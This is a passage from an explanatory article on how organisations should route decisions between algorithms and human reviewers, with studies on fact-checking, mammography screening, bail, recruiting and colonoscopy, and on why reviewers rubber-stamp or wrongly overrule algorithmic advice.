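| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Delegate |

At 0.70 the person is slightly better than automation, but not by enough to justify the review. At 0.95 the person makes the decision worse. They could have been right 95% of the time by copying the AI, so a $V$ of 0.88 means they departed from it too often. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse than automation, so the only reason to automate would be to save the resources that review uses.

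The shape of $V$ also shows how much to tell the person. Suppose the AI puts half of the delegated cases at 0.4 and half at 0.6, and people are right 66% of the time when they see either figure. If they were right only 62% of the time when shown just the average, 0.5, hiding the exact figures would lower their accuracy by 4 percentage points. Full disclosure is best whenever $V$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. If people stop looking carefully when the AI seems confident, the curve can bend the other way, and a vaguer message may produce better decisions. The same worry about effort led Athey and colleagues to consider deliberately weakening an AI.

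To estimate $V$, an organisation needs decisions that people made after seeing the AI's probability, along with the true answers. It can then combine $V$ with the distribution of the AI's probabilities to predict how accurate a policy would be before trying it. If reviews are free and $V$ is convex, for example, the best policy will be right with probability

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{V(x),\,x,\,1-x\}\big]$$

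### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on nearly 42,000 short statements written from Wikipedia pages, about 65% of them true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers took its probabilities for the words "true" and "false", sorted the scores into 200 groups and calibrated each group against the share of its statements that were true.

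In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI's calibrated probability. They could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accurate probability estimates improved their chance of winning $20. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI.

People and automation did similarly well on average, but people did better when the AI's probability was between 0.33 and 0.69 and worse outside that range. When the probability was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the probability was 0 or 1 than when it was 0.5, but $V$ was still roughly convex, so the estimates supported showing people the AI's exact probability.

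In the second stage, in September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under each of five policies. Agarwal and colleagues had already used the first stage to predict each policy's accuracy.

| Policy | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people see the AI's probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases; people don't see it on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
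| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels ("stoplight") | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points. The participants judged only the delegated statements, and Agarwal and colleagues calculated the accuracy of the automated ones from the AI's calibrated probabilities.

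Once the system automated the confident cases, showing people the AI's probability on the others raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This makes sense because a probability of 0.55 gives a person very little information. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from dividing the statements between people and the AI, rather than from having both consider the same one. Automating confident cases was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help. It also cut the average time people spent per statement, counting the automated ones, from 45 seconds to 20.

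A more elaborate system would not have helped much either. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best possible way to combine each participant's answer with the AI's probability would be right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best policy they tested.

The AI's assessment is more useful where the law or public opinion requires a person to decide every case. Showing it to that person raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and showing it as one of three levels worked as well as giving an exact probability.

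People did worse than automation on confident cases mainly because they trusted their own evidence too much. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would have added only 0.1. In an earlier experiment, though, professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so this explanation may not apply to experts.

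The cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69 won't carry over to other jobs. The participants were amateurs checking trivia, and under a re-estimate with a 2026 model, people would review far fewer cases. More usefully, one round of data predicted the effects of policies that nobody had yet tried.

### When the estimates stop working

The method's key assumption is that $V$ doesn't change with the policy. A person who sees a probability of 0.6 has to be equally accurate whatever rule selected the case and however the system words the message.

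This fails when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. In an extreme case, their judgments always match. When the AI is undecided about a statement, the person is too and will be right half the time. Now suppose the AI is certain about every statement, half of them are true, and the system shows the person only a probability of 0.5. The person is also certain and gets every statement right, even though the message is the same as when both were undecided.

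In the experiment, the correlation between people's views and the AI's was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones, so the assumption came close to holding. The largest error in the predictions was for people working without the AI, who did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people. The error could be much larger in a hospital where the radiologist and the AI look at the same image and nothing else.

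$V$ can also change in ways that a short online experiment would miss. Reviewers who receive only doubtful cases may get tired or lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. They may also learn more about the cases they see most often. An organisation that estimates $V$ in a pilot should measure it again a few months after the new rule starts.

Even so, assuming that $V$ is stable gave better predictions than assuming that people's accuracy on each case is fixed. Under the stoplight policy, people were right about 73% of the statements in the lowest group and 78% in the highest. The predictions from $V$ were 73% and 79%. Predictions based on how people had judged the same kinds of statement without the AI's help were too low, at 61% and 74%, because they didn't account for how people would respond to the signal.

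For the same reason, exaggerating the AI's confidence is unlikely to stop people from ignoring it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a designer who expected people to take the exaggerated figures at face value would predict an accuracy of 74.7%. Once people learned what the figures really meant, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly lower than with unexaggerated figures. The hotel managers who discounted inflated price recommendations seem to have learned that the recommendations were too high.

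### One radiologist or two

The formula $\max(x,1-x)$ treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but in cancer screening a missed cancer is far worse than a needless recall for more tests. If a miss costs $L$ and a needless recall costs $K$, clearing a woman has an expected cost of $xL$ and recalling her has an expected cost of $(1-x)K$. These are equal when

$$x=\frac{K}{K+L}$$

If a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the hardest decisions are at a cancer risk of 1%, not 50%. A scan with a 5% risk therefore deserves close attention, even though it may look like a confident "healthy". This gives a screening programme good reason to devote more of its radiologists' time to the scans with the highest risk.

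The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a rule like this in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. An AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans expected at each level. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more and flagged the riskiest 1%. Radiologists were to recall the women in that 1% unless the flag was an obvious false alarm.

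Double reading a tenth of scans and single reading the rest should take about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. An interim analysis of about 80,000 women found 1.16 readings per woman instead of 2.08, a 44% cut in reading work. These figures include the meetings at which radiologists discussed difficult scans.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) gives the trial's final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due (or within two years). There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

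The trial's designers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the saving in work. The top of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so the procedure narrowly passed. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers.

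The evidence that AI-supported screening detects more cancer is stronger. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, a known risk of more sensitive screening.

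Better routing probably can't explain the whole increase, because nine-tenths of the women had fewer radiologists reading their scans than before. The marks on suspicious areas and the instruction to recall the riskiest 1% may have mattered more. The trial tested these changes together, so it doesn't show what routing would achieve alone. It also doesn't show that low-risk scans could go unread, since at least one radiologist read every scan.

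Springer Medicine reports that 136 of the 490 scans with the highest risk scores in the interim analysis turned out to show cancer. Those 490 scans were 1.2% of the total but accounted for more than half of the 244 cancers that AI-supported screening had found by then.

Two precautions in the trial would be useful elsewhere. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. Healthcare in Europe reports that the AI failed to score 0.8% of scans, so the trial sent those to two radiologists. Any routing rule needs a default for cases the algorithm can't process, and that default should normally be the more careful option.

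### Sending part of a case

A person may not need to review a whole case. In *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), Tan, Sagan and colleagues consider long documents, such as medical records or scientific papers, that an expert judges on several aspects before reaching an overall view. An AI scores every aspect cheaply, and the organisation can afford to ask an expert about only a few.

If the outcome depends on the scores in a linear way, the value of asking about a single aspect $j$ is

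$$R_j=\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(H_{j,\perp})$$

The term $H_{j,\perp}$ is the part of the expert's score that can't be predicted from the AI's scores, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly that part predicts the outcome. Suppose aspect A has a $\beta$ of 2 and its unpredictable part has a variance of 0.01, while aspect B has a $\beta$ of 1 and a variance of 0.09. Asking about A is worth $2^2 \times 0.01 = 0.04$ and asking about B is worth $1^2 \times 0.09 = 0.09$, so the expert should look at B, even though A has the stronger link to the outcome.

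An expert has more to add when the AI's errors vary from paper to paper than when they are constant, so a large gap between their scores is not in itself a reason to ask the expert. If an AI always rates clarity two points too high, the organisation can subtract two points. But if the AI rates nearly every paper's evidence as sound, and human reviewers disagree with it about some papers and not others, a fixed adjustment won't correct its scores.

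Tan and colleagues tried this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They split reviewing into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of the evidence, and predicted the average score each paper's reviewers gave it. Predictions that used the AI's scores plus human views on three well-chosen aspects were almost as accurate as those that used human views on all ten. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by how much the AI and the humans disagreed, worked substantially worse.

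Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human views from finished reviews, so no reviewer judged only three aspects. They acknowledge that this probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice. The time saved is also uncertain, because a reviewer may have to read most of a paper to judge how rigorous its evidence is. The approach looks more promising where the parts of a case can be judged separately. For example, an expert could value the collateral for a loan without reading the rest of the application.

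The same three aspects were best for every paper, so a conference could choose them once instead of using software to choose them for each paper. Choosing separately for each case did help in a simulation with several distinct types of case.

### When there are too few reviewers

A threshold based on probability doesn't limit how many cases reach the reviewers. If there are too many, the organisation should rank them by the expected gain from review, $V(x)-\max(x,1-x)$, and start at the top. If reviews take different amounts of time, it should rank them by gain per minute.

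Reviewing only the cases where the AI is least certain can preserve most of the benefit of human review. In the fact-checking experiment, the gain from review was about 12 points when the AI was most uncertain and fell to zero at scores of 0.33 and 0.69. If the gain falls in a straight line and the cases are spread evenly across that range, reviewing the half nearest the middle captures three-quarters of the benefit, compared with half for the same number of cases reviewed in order of arrival.

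Another option is to fix the share of cases that people review, as MASAI did by giving two readers to roughly the top tenth of scans. A fixed share makes staffing easier to plan, but it doesn't rise when difficult cases become more common. When the queue varies from day to day, reviewers also need to save some time for later cases. As with the caseworkers' limited overrides, it is a mistake to use a reviewer's last hour on a case that would benefit little from review if one that would benefit more is likely to arrive before the end of the day.

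Overloaded reviewers are also likely to be less accurate. The participants in the fact-checking experiment took about 45 seconds per statement, so their $V$ would be a poor guide to the $V$ of reviewers who had 10 seconds. An organisation should therefore estimate $V$ at the pace it expects people to work.

Giving each reviewer a different threshold may not be worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues divided participants by their earlier accuracy, effort, confidence or understanding of the instructions, and calculated the best policy for each group. Although some groups clearly performed better than others, separate policies raised predicted accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

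### How to tell that a threshold is wrong

If a threshold is in the right place, the benefit of reviewing a case at the boundary roughly equals the cost of the review. An organisation can check this by comparing how well people and the algorithm do on cases just inside and just outside the range that people review. To do so, it has to record the algorithm's answers on cases delegated to people, mix a random sample of automated cases into the reviewers' ordinary queue, and find out the correct answers for these cases.

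Suppose a review costs 5% as much as a mistake, so it has to raise accuracy by at least 5 points. An audit finds the following:

| Cases | Algorithm is right | Person is right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just inside the range people review | 66% | 75% | 9 points |
| Just outside it | 71% | 78% | 7 points |

Here the organisation is automating too much, because reviewing cases just outside the range would still be worth more than it costs. If the gain just inside the range were only 1 point, the organisation would be sending people too many cases. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal either problem, because it combines cases near the boundary with many others that the threshold doesn't affect.

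Calibration can also drift as the data change. If the algorithm is 95% confident in each of 400 automated cases, about 20 should be wrong. If an audit finds 40 errors, the algorithm has become overconfident and is deciding cases that people should review. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues warn in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* that such changes cause consistent failures, unlike the occasional odd case, and may affect only one subgroup. An audit should therefore also check the groups most likely to have changed, such as customers from a new region.

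A sudden change in the share of cases the algorithm defers to a person is a warning sign that takes less work to monitor. If the share rises from 10% to 18% in a month, either the cases or the algorithm has changed. When a system always defers a fixed share, its operators should track the algorithm's scores instead.

An organisation that replaces its algorithm can keep its estimate of $V$ and its cut-offs if the new algorithm is calibrated and draws on similar evidence. In that case, only the number of cases in the range will change. The organisation has to measure $V$ again if the new algorithm uses information that only the reviewers used to have, or if the reviewers change.

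## Why reviewers approve wrong decisions, and what helps

Sending the right cases to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer catches the wrong decisions among them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. In the break-even sum, it lowers $c$, the share of errors the reviewer catches. It has several causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

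The worry is much older than machine learning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about people who operate industrial plants and fly aircraft. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, which often means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. They install the system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because the computer weighs more factors, and weighs them faster, than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

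Bainbridge's argument is too pessimistic about some gatekeepers. A loan officer who has visited an applicant's bakery can notice that the algorithm has missed something without repeating its calculation. But the argument fully applies to a reviewer who has only the algorithm's own inputs.

### Rare errors and long queues

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

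A more accurate algorithm makes this problem worse because reviewers encounter fewer errors. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 cases a day. If the algorithm is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer encounters five errors a day. If it is wrong 0.2% of the time, the reviewer encounters about one a week and spends the rest of the week confirming correct decisions. The half-hour limit may not apply to office work, where each case requires a response. But the operators' logs suggest that people can come to give required responses automatically.

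Reviewers also approve wrong decisions when they have too little time for each file. If reading a file properly takes three minutes, a reviewer can read 140 in seven hours. An organisation that sends 700 allows an average of 36 seconds for each, even if its policy requires careful review.

Health insurance provides an extreme case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the process helped it pay for routine procedures faster. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors must have signed without reading the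 files, and even good doctors can't catch errors that way.

### Trusting a good algorithm

People also check less when they expect the algorithm to be right. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The recruiters had to choose whom to interview for a software job based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how good each applicant was at mathematics.

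Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications, learning after each whether they had been correct, and then reviewed another 32 without feedback. The main results cover only those 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
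|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. There is much weaker evidence that they also made better decisions. The two groups' interview decisions were about equally accurate, and the group with the weaker AI did better only on a score that also counts recruiters' confidence, where the difference was borderline statistically significant. Most of the weaker AI's benefit came from more experienced recruiters.

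The figures for accuracy and for following the AI also imply roughly how many errors each group caught. Recruiters with the 85% AI must have overruled about half of its wrong recommendations and a fifth of its right ones, while those with the 75% AI overruled about 95% of the wrong ones and nearly a third of the right ones. The 95% is probably too high, and all these figures are based on rounded averages. But they fit the idea that people who expect errors look harder for them and, as a result, also reject more correct advice.

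Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same results. The better AI was right 85% of the time alone, but the recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its recommendations. Collins also points out that the instructions for the two AIs differed in tone as well as in the stated accuracy. They described one as having performed "very well" and the other only "well", which may explain some of the difference in effort.

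Both readings can be correct, because the better AI made recruiters less careful and they still overruled it too often. For a task like this one, Collins's conclusion that the firm should remove the recruiters is hard to dispute. The loss of effort matters more in jobs where a careful person can improve on the algorithm.

Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a model in which a reviewer can either accept the AI's answer or make the effort to find the right one for certain. Suppose the reviewer finds the effort worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 10%. When the AI's answer has an 80% chance of being right, the reviewer checks it and is always right. When a better AI's answer has a 95% chance of being right, the reviewer accepts it and is wrong 5% of the time. As in Athey and colleagues' model, the organisation can then get worse decisions with a better AI because the person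 makes less effort.

This result depends on checking being all or nothing. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models reviewers who can gather as much or as little evidence as they like, where removing more uncertainty takes more effort. In this model, advice never makes decisions worse on average when a case has only two possible states, such as qualified or unqualified. With three or more states, it can, because advice may make the reviewer sure enough to stop investigating when there is still something important to find. For example, a doctor who has learned that a patient probably can't tolerate a treatment may not run the test that would have shown how badly the patient needs it.

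### Disagreement and blame

Reviewers may also approve a decision they doubt because disagreeing is risky for them. If they overrule the algorithm and turn out to be wrong, they take all the blame instead of sharing it with the algorithm's designer, as they would for a bad decision they had approved.

Kentucky's courts offer unusually good evidence because the state introduced a recommendation without changing the prediction behind it. In early 2011, a court officer phoned a judge soon after an arrest, described the case, and reported whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The judge then decided within minutes whether to require money for release. From June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed only had to give a short reason, such as "flight risk".

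Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared decisions before and after the law took effect. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who didn't have to pay rose immediately by 15–20 percentage points. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

Part of the rise could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required them to take the levels into account. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the cases in which they were not, Albright finds that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off for high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though the risk level could hardly have given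 judges any new information about them.

So the recommendation changed decisions without adding information. Albright argues that it did so by reducing the judges' share of the blame for a mistake. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In a 2024 draft, Albright mentions New York judges who said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. But Kentucky's judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should do what the legislature wanted.

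The study also does not show that the additional lenient decisions were wrong. The recommendation covered about 90% of defendants, whereas judges had previously been lenient to only 32%, so the legislature was clearly asking for a change of policy. The finding matters for gatekeeping because a badly chosen recommendation would presumably influence judges in the same way.

The judges didn't become rubber stamps, however. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, whereas it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. (Release rates and bail terms are different measures, since some people who have to pay can afford to.)

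*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default that carries a penalty for departing from it. Let $J$ be the loss from jailing someone who would not have offended, and $R$ the loss from releasing someone who offends. Without a recommendation, the judge should jail a defendant if the risk of offending is above $J/(J+R)$, the same kind of threshold as in cancer screening.

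Now suppose that judges suffer a personal penalty when they overrule the algorithm and turn out to be wrong. Call it $\Delta_R$ for a wrongful release and $\Delta_J$ for a wrongful detention. The threshold becomes

$$\frac{J}{J+R+\Delta_R}\ \text{ if the algorithm recommends jail,}\qquad \frac{J+\Delta_J}{J+\Delta_J+R}\ \text{ if it recommends release.}$$

With $J=1$, $R=4$, $\Delta_R=5$ and $\Delta_J=1$, the thresholds are:

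| Recommendation | The judge jails if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Jail | 10% |
| Release | 33% |

Suppose a judge considers everything, including the algorithm's advice, and estimates the risk at 15%. The right decision is to release the defendant, but the judge will follow a recommendation to jail. Anything the judge knows that the algorithm doesn't then has no effect on the outcome.

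It is hard to tell from decisions alone what motivates people. If following a recommendation to release halved the blame for a bad release, $R$ would fall from 4 to 2 and the threshold would also be 33%. Kentucky's records would therefore look the same whether people were blamed less for following a recommendation or punished for going against it.

Some organisations make the penalty explicit. *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (STAT, 2023) reported that a subsidiary of the insurer set its staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was only a guide, but 1% of a 20-day stay is about five hours. Even if staff have to meet such a target only on average, they have to balance each longer stay with a shorter one, whatever the patients need.

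### Following good and bad advice alike

A reviewer can fail to stop bad decisions even without approving nearly everything. European Commission researchers found this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

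The researchers had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that measured whether they paid back money. They then trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left both out. Each professional chose one person from each of 12 pairs, as if hiring or lending, with advice from a generic model, advice from a fair model or no advice. Their pay depended on how well the person they chose had done. The researchers warned those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

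The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice. They slightly favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians.

Yet they didn't follow either model much. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. The advice influenced them slightly, and about as much when it was discriminatory as when it was fair.

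The pay may explain some of this. The generic models were more accurate on the data used to build them (about 91% against 85%), so a professional who cared only about money had some reason to prefer them. This incentive makes the experiment more realistic, since employers also reward results, and participants said in follow-up interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An organisation that wants its reviewers to stop discrimination has to tell them so and make sure their pay reflects it.

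### Losing the skill to disagree

Bainbridge also argued that people who stop doing a task lose the ability to judge or repair it. An operator who used to run a plant by hand and now only monitors it may eventually become inexperienced again. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills operators had learned before automation, and that the next generation wouldn't have them.

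The best-known recent evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes suspicious growths. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

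The study doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. Nobody assigned the AI at random, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. How patients were chosen seems especially important to measure, because once the centres had AI, the colonoscopies that doctors still did without it may not have been typical.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

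| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but they didn't detectably learn from it.

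The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a modest fall in the odds of finding a growth would fit both. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian estimate is compatible with a range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, and the Polish estimate with a fall of 11% to 47%. The Norwegian trial also had no group that never used AI, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last period. It is reasonable to treat loss of skill as a real possibility that hospitals should measure, but not as an established effect of using AI for a few months.

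### Approving what AI agents do

Most of these problems occur together when people supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running software. An agent may ask its user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so a single task can produce dozens of requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approve 93% of such requests, and warned that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

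An approval rate of 93% doesn't prove that users are careless. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, users who refuse 70 may have stopped all 10 or none of them. The important measure is how many of the dangerous requests they refuse.

Many users eventually stop approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each action in advance to interrupting when they object.

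That may well be a better use of their attention, but it is also the monitoring job that Bainbridge described. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A user who looks up after an agent has worked alone for an hour lacks that feel, and will need time to develop it before intervening is likely to help.

### What has been tested

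*Planted errors* are wrong recommendations that the organisation inserts on purpose and removes before they do harm. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Planting errors makes them less rare and lets the organisation measure the reviewer's catch rate directly. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 45% and 74%, which is enough to tell whether the check is working.

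Dell'Acqua's experiment tests planting errors only indirectly, because the weaker AI's errors were real. It suggests that people who expect more errors spend more time looking, but not that their yes-or-no decisions improve much. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some cases are tests, and revealing each test right after they decide, should reduce this loss of trust. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the planted ones.

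The evidence is more direct for *asking for a first judgement before showing the advice*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ways of presenting an AI's advice in an online experiment. People accepted wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they saw it immediately with an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least. The extra work can also harm performance. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators did worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. That is another reason to ask for first judgements only on a sample of cases, or where an error would be serious.

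*Workload limits* are necessary where reviews take seconds, because nobody can catch an error in a file they haven't had time to open. But more time alone isn't enough. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study took over 50% longer with the weaker AI and made about the same share of correct decisions. An organisation can find a suitable limit by having reviewers work at different speeds on files with the same kinds of planted error and seeing where the catch rate starts to fall.

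*Protecting people who object* has indirect support from the Kentucky evidence, where judges' decisions changed when the recommendation did, apparently because the blame for mistakes changed too. No experiment described here has tested protection itself. A sensible version would judge reviewers on what they knew at the time and never on how closely they match the algorithm. It would also require the same paperwork for approving a decision as for rejecting it, because extra paperwork for objectors discourages them from objecting.

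McLaughlin and Spiess instead propose that the algorithm give no recommendation when it is unsure. In their model, this can produce better decisions because the person can use private information without going against a recommendation. Withholding the recommendation loses some information, but only a little in borderline cases. The result is theoretical, but it would be fairly easy to test by hiding the recommendation on a random half of borderline cases.

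For *practice without the algorithm*, Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or using a simulator where that is too risky. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge thought training should teach general problem-solving strategies. The colonoscopy studies measured what happened to unaided skill but didn't test whether regular practice protects it. Even so, in many jobs it takes little time to do a few cases each week unaided, and the results show whether the reviewer could still do the work if the algorithm failed.

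Reviewers also need to know how their decisions turned out. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the European Commission's summary of its experiment, recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. The professionals in the experiment had complained that without feedback they couldn't judge themselves or the AI.

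### Warning signs

The most useful sign is an approval rate that doesn't vary with the difficulty of the case. In this example, two reviewers each handle 1,000 cases and approve 950:

| | Reviewer A approves | Reviewer B approves |
|---|---|---|
| 600 easy cases | 99% | 95% |
| 300 moderate cases | 95% | 95% |
| 100 hard cases | 71% | 95% |
| **All cases** | **95%** | **95%** |

If the algorithm makes most of its errors on hard cases, reviewer A is objecting to roughly the right cases and reviewer B probably isn't reading the files. The organisation should define difficulty without using the reviewers' decisions, for example by the algorithm's confidence or its error rate in a random audit.

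Other signs are also visible in ordinary records:

- Reviews take the same time whether the file is 2 pages long or 40, or less time than anyone would need to read it.
- Approvals rise towards the end of a shift, or whenever the queue grows.
- Overrides drop after a manager criticises someone for one, or after the organisation sets a target for agreement with the algorithm.
- Reviewers often abandon a correct first judgement once they see the recommendation.
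- The algorithm changes, or a data feed breaks, and the override rate stays the same.
- Reviewers can't say what would have made them reject the last case they approved.

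## Why reviewers overrule correct decisions, and what helps

Reviewers who read every file carefully can still make decisions worse by overruling correct recommendations. In the break-even sum, this raises $b$, the share of correct decisions the reviewer blocks. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study seem to have done this often.

Reviewers sometimes overrule correct decisions because they distrust the algorithm. A manager who dislikes taking advice from software will give it too little weight in every case. But people who have nothing against algorithms also overrule them at the wrong times, because they misjudge how much their own evidence adds. Persuading reviewers to trust the algorithm more may help with distrust, but it won't help someone who trusts it about the right amount on average and overrules it in the wrong cases.

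### Seeing the algorithm make mistakes

The best-known experiments on distrust are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In one of them, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same application details. Some participants first saw the model's predictions for 15 students next to the true results, some made their own predictions and saw how those turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. They all then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions for ten more students or on the model's.

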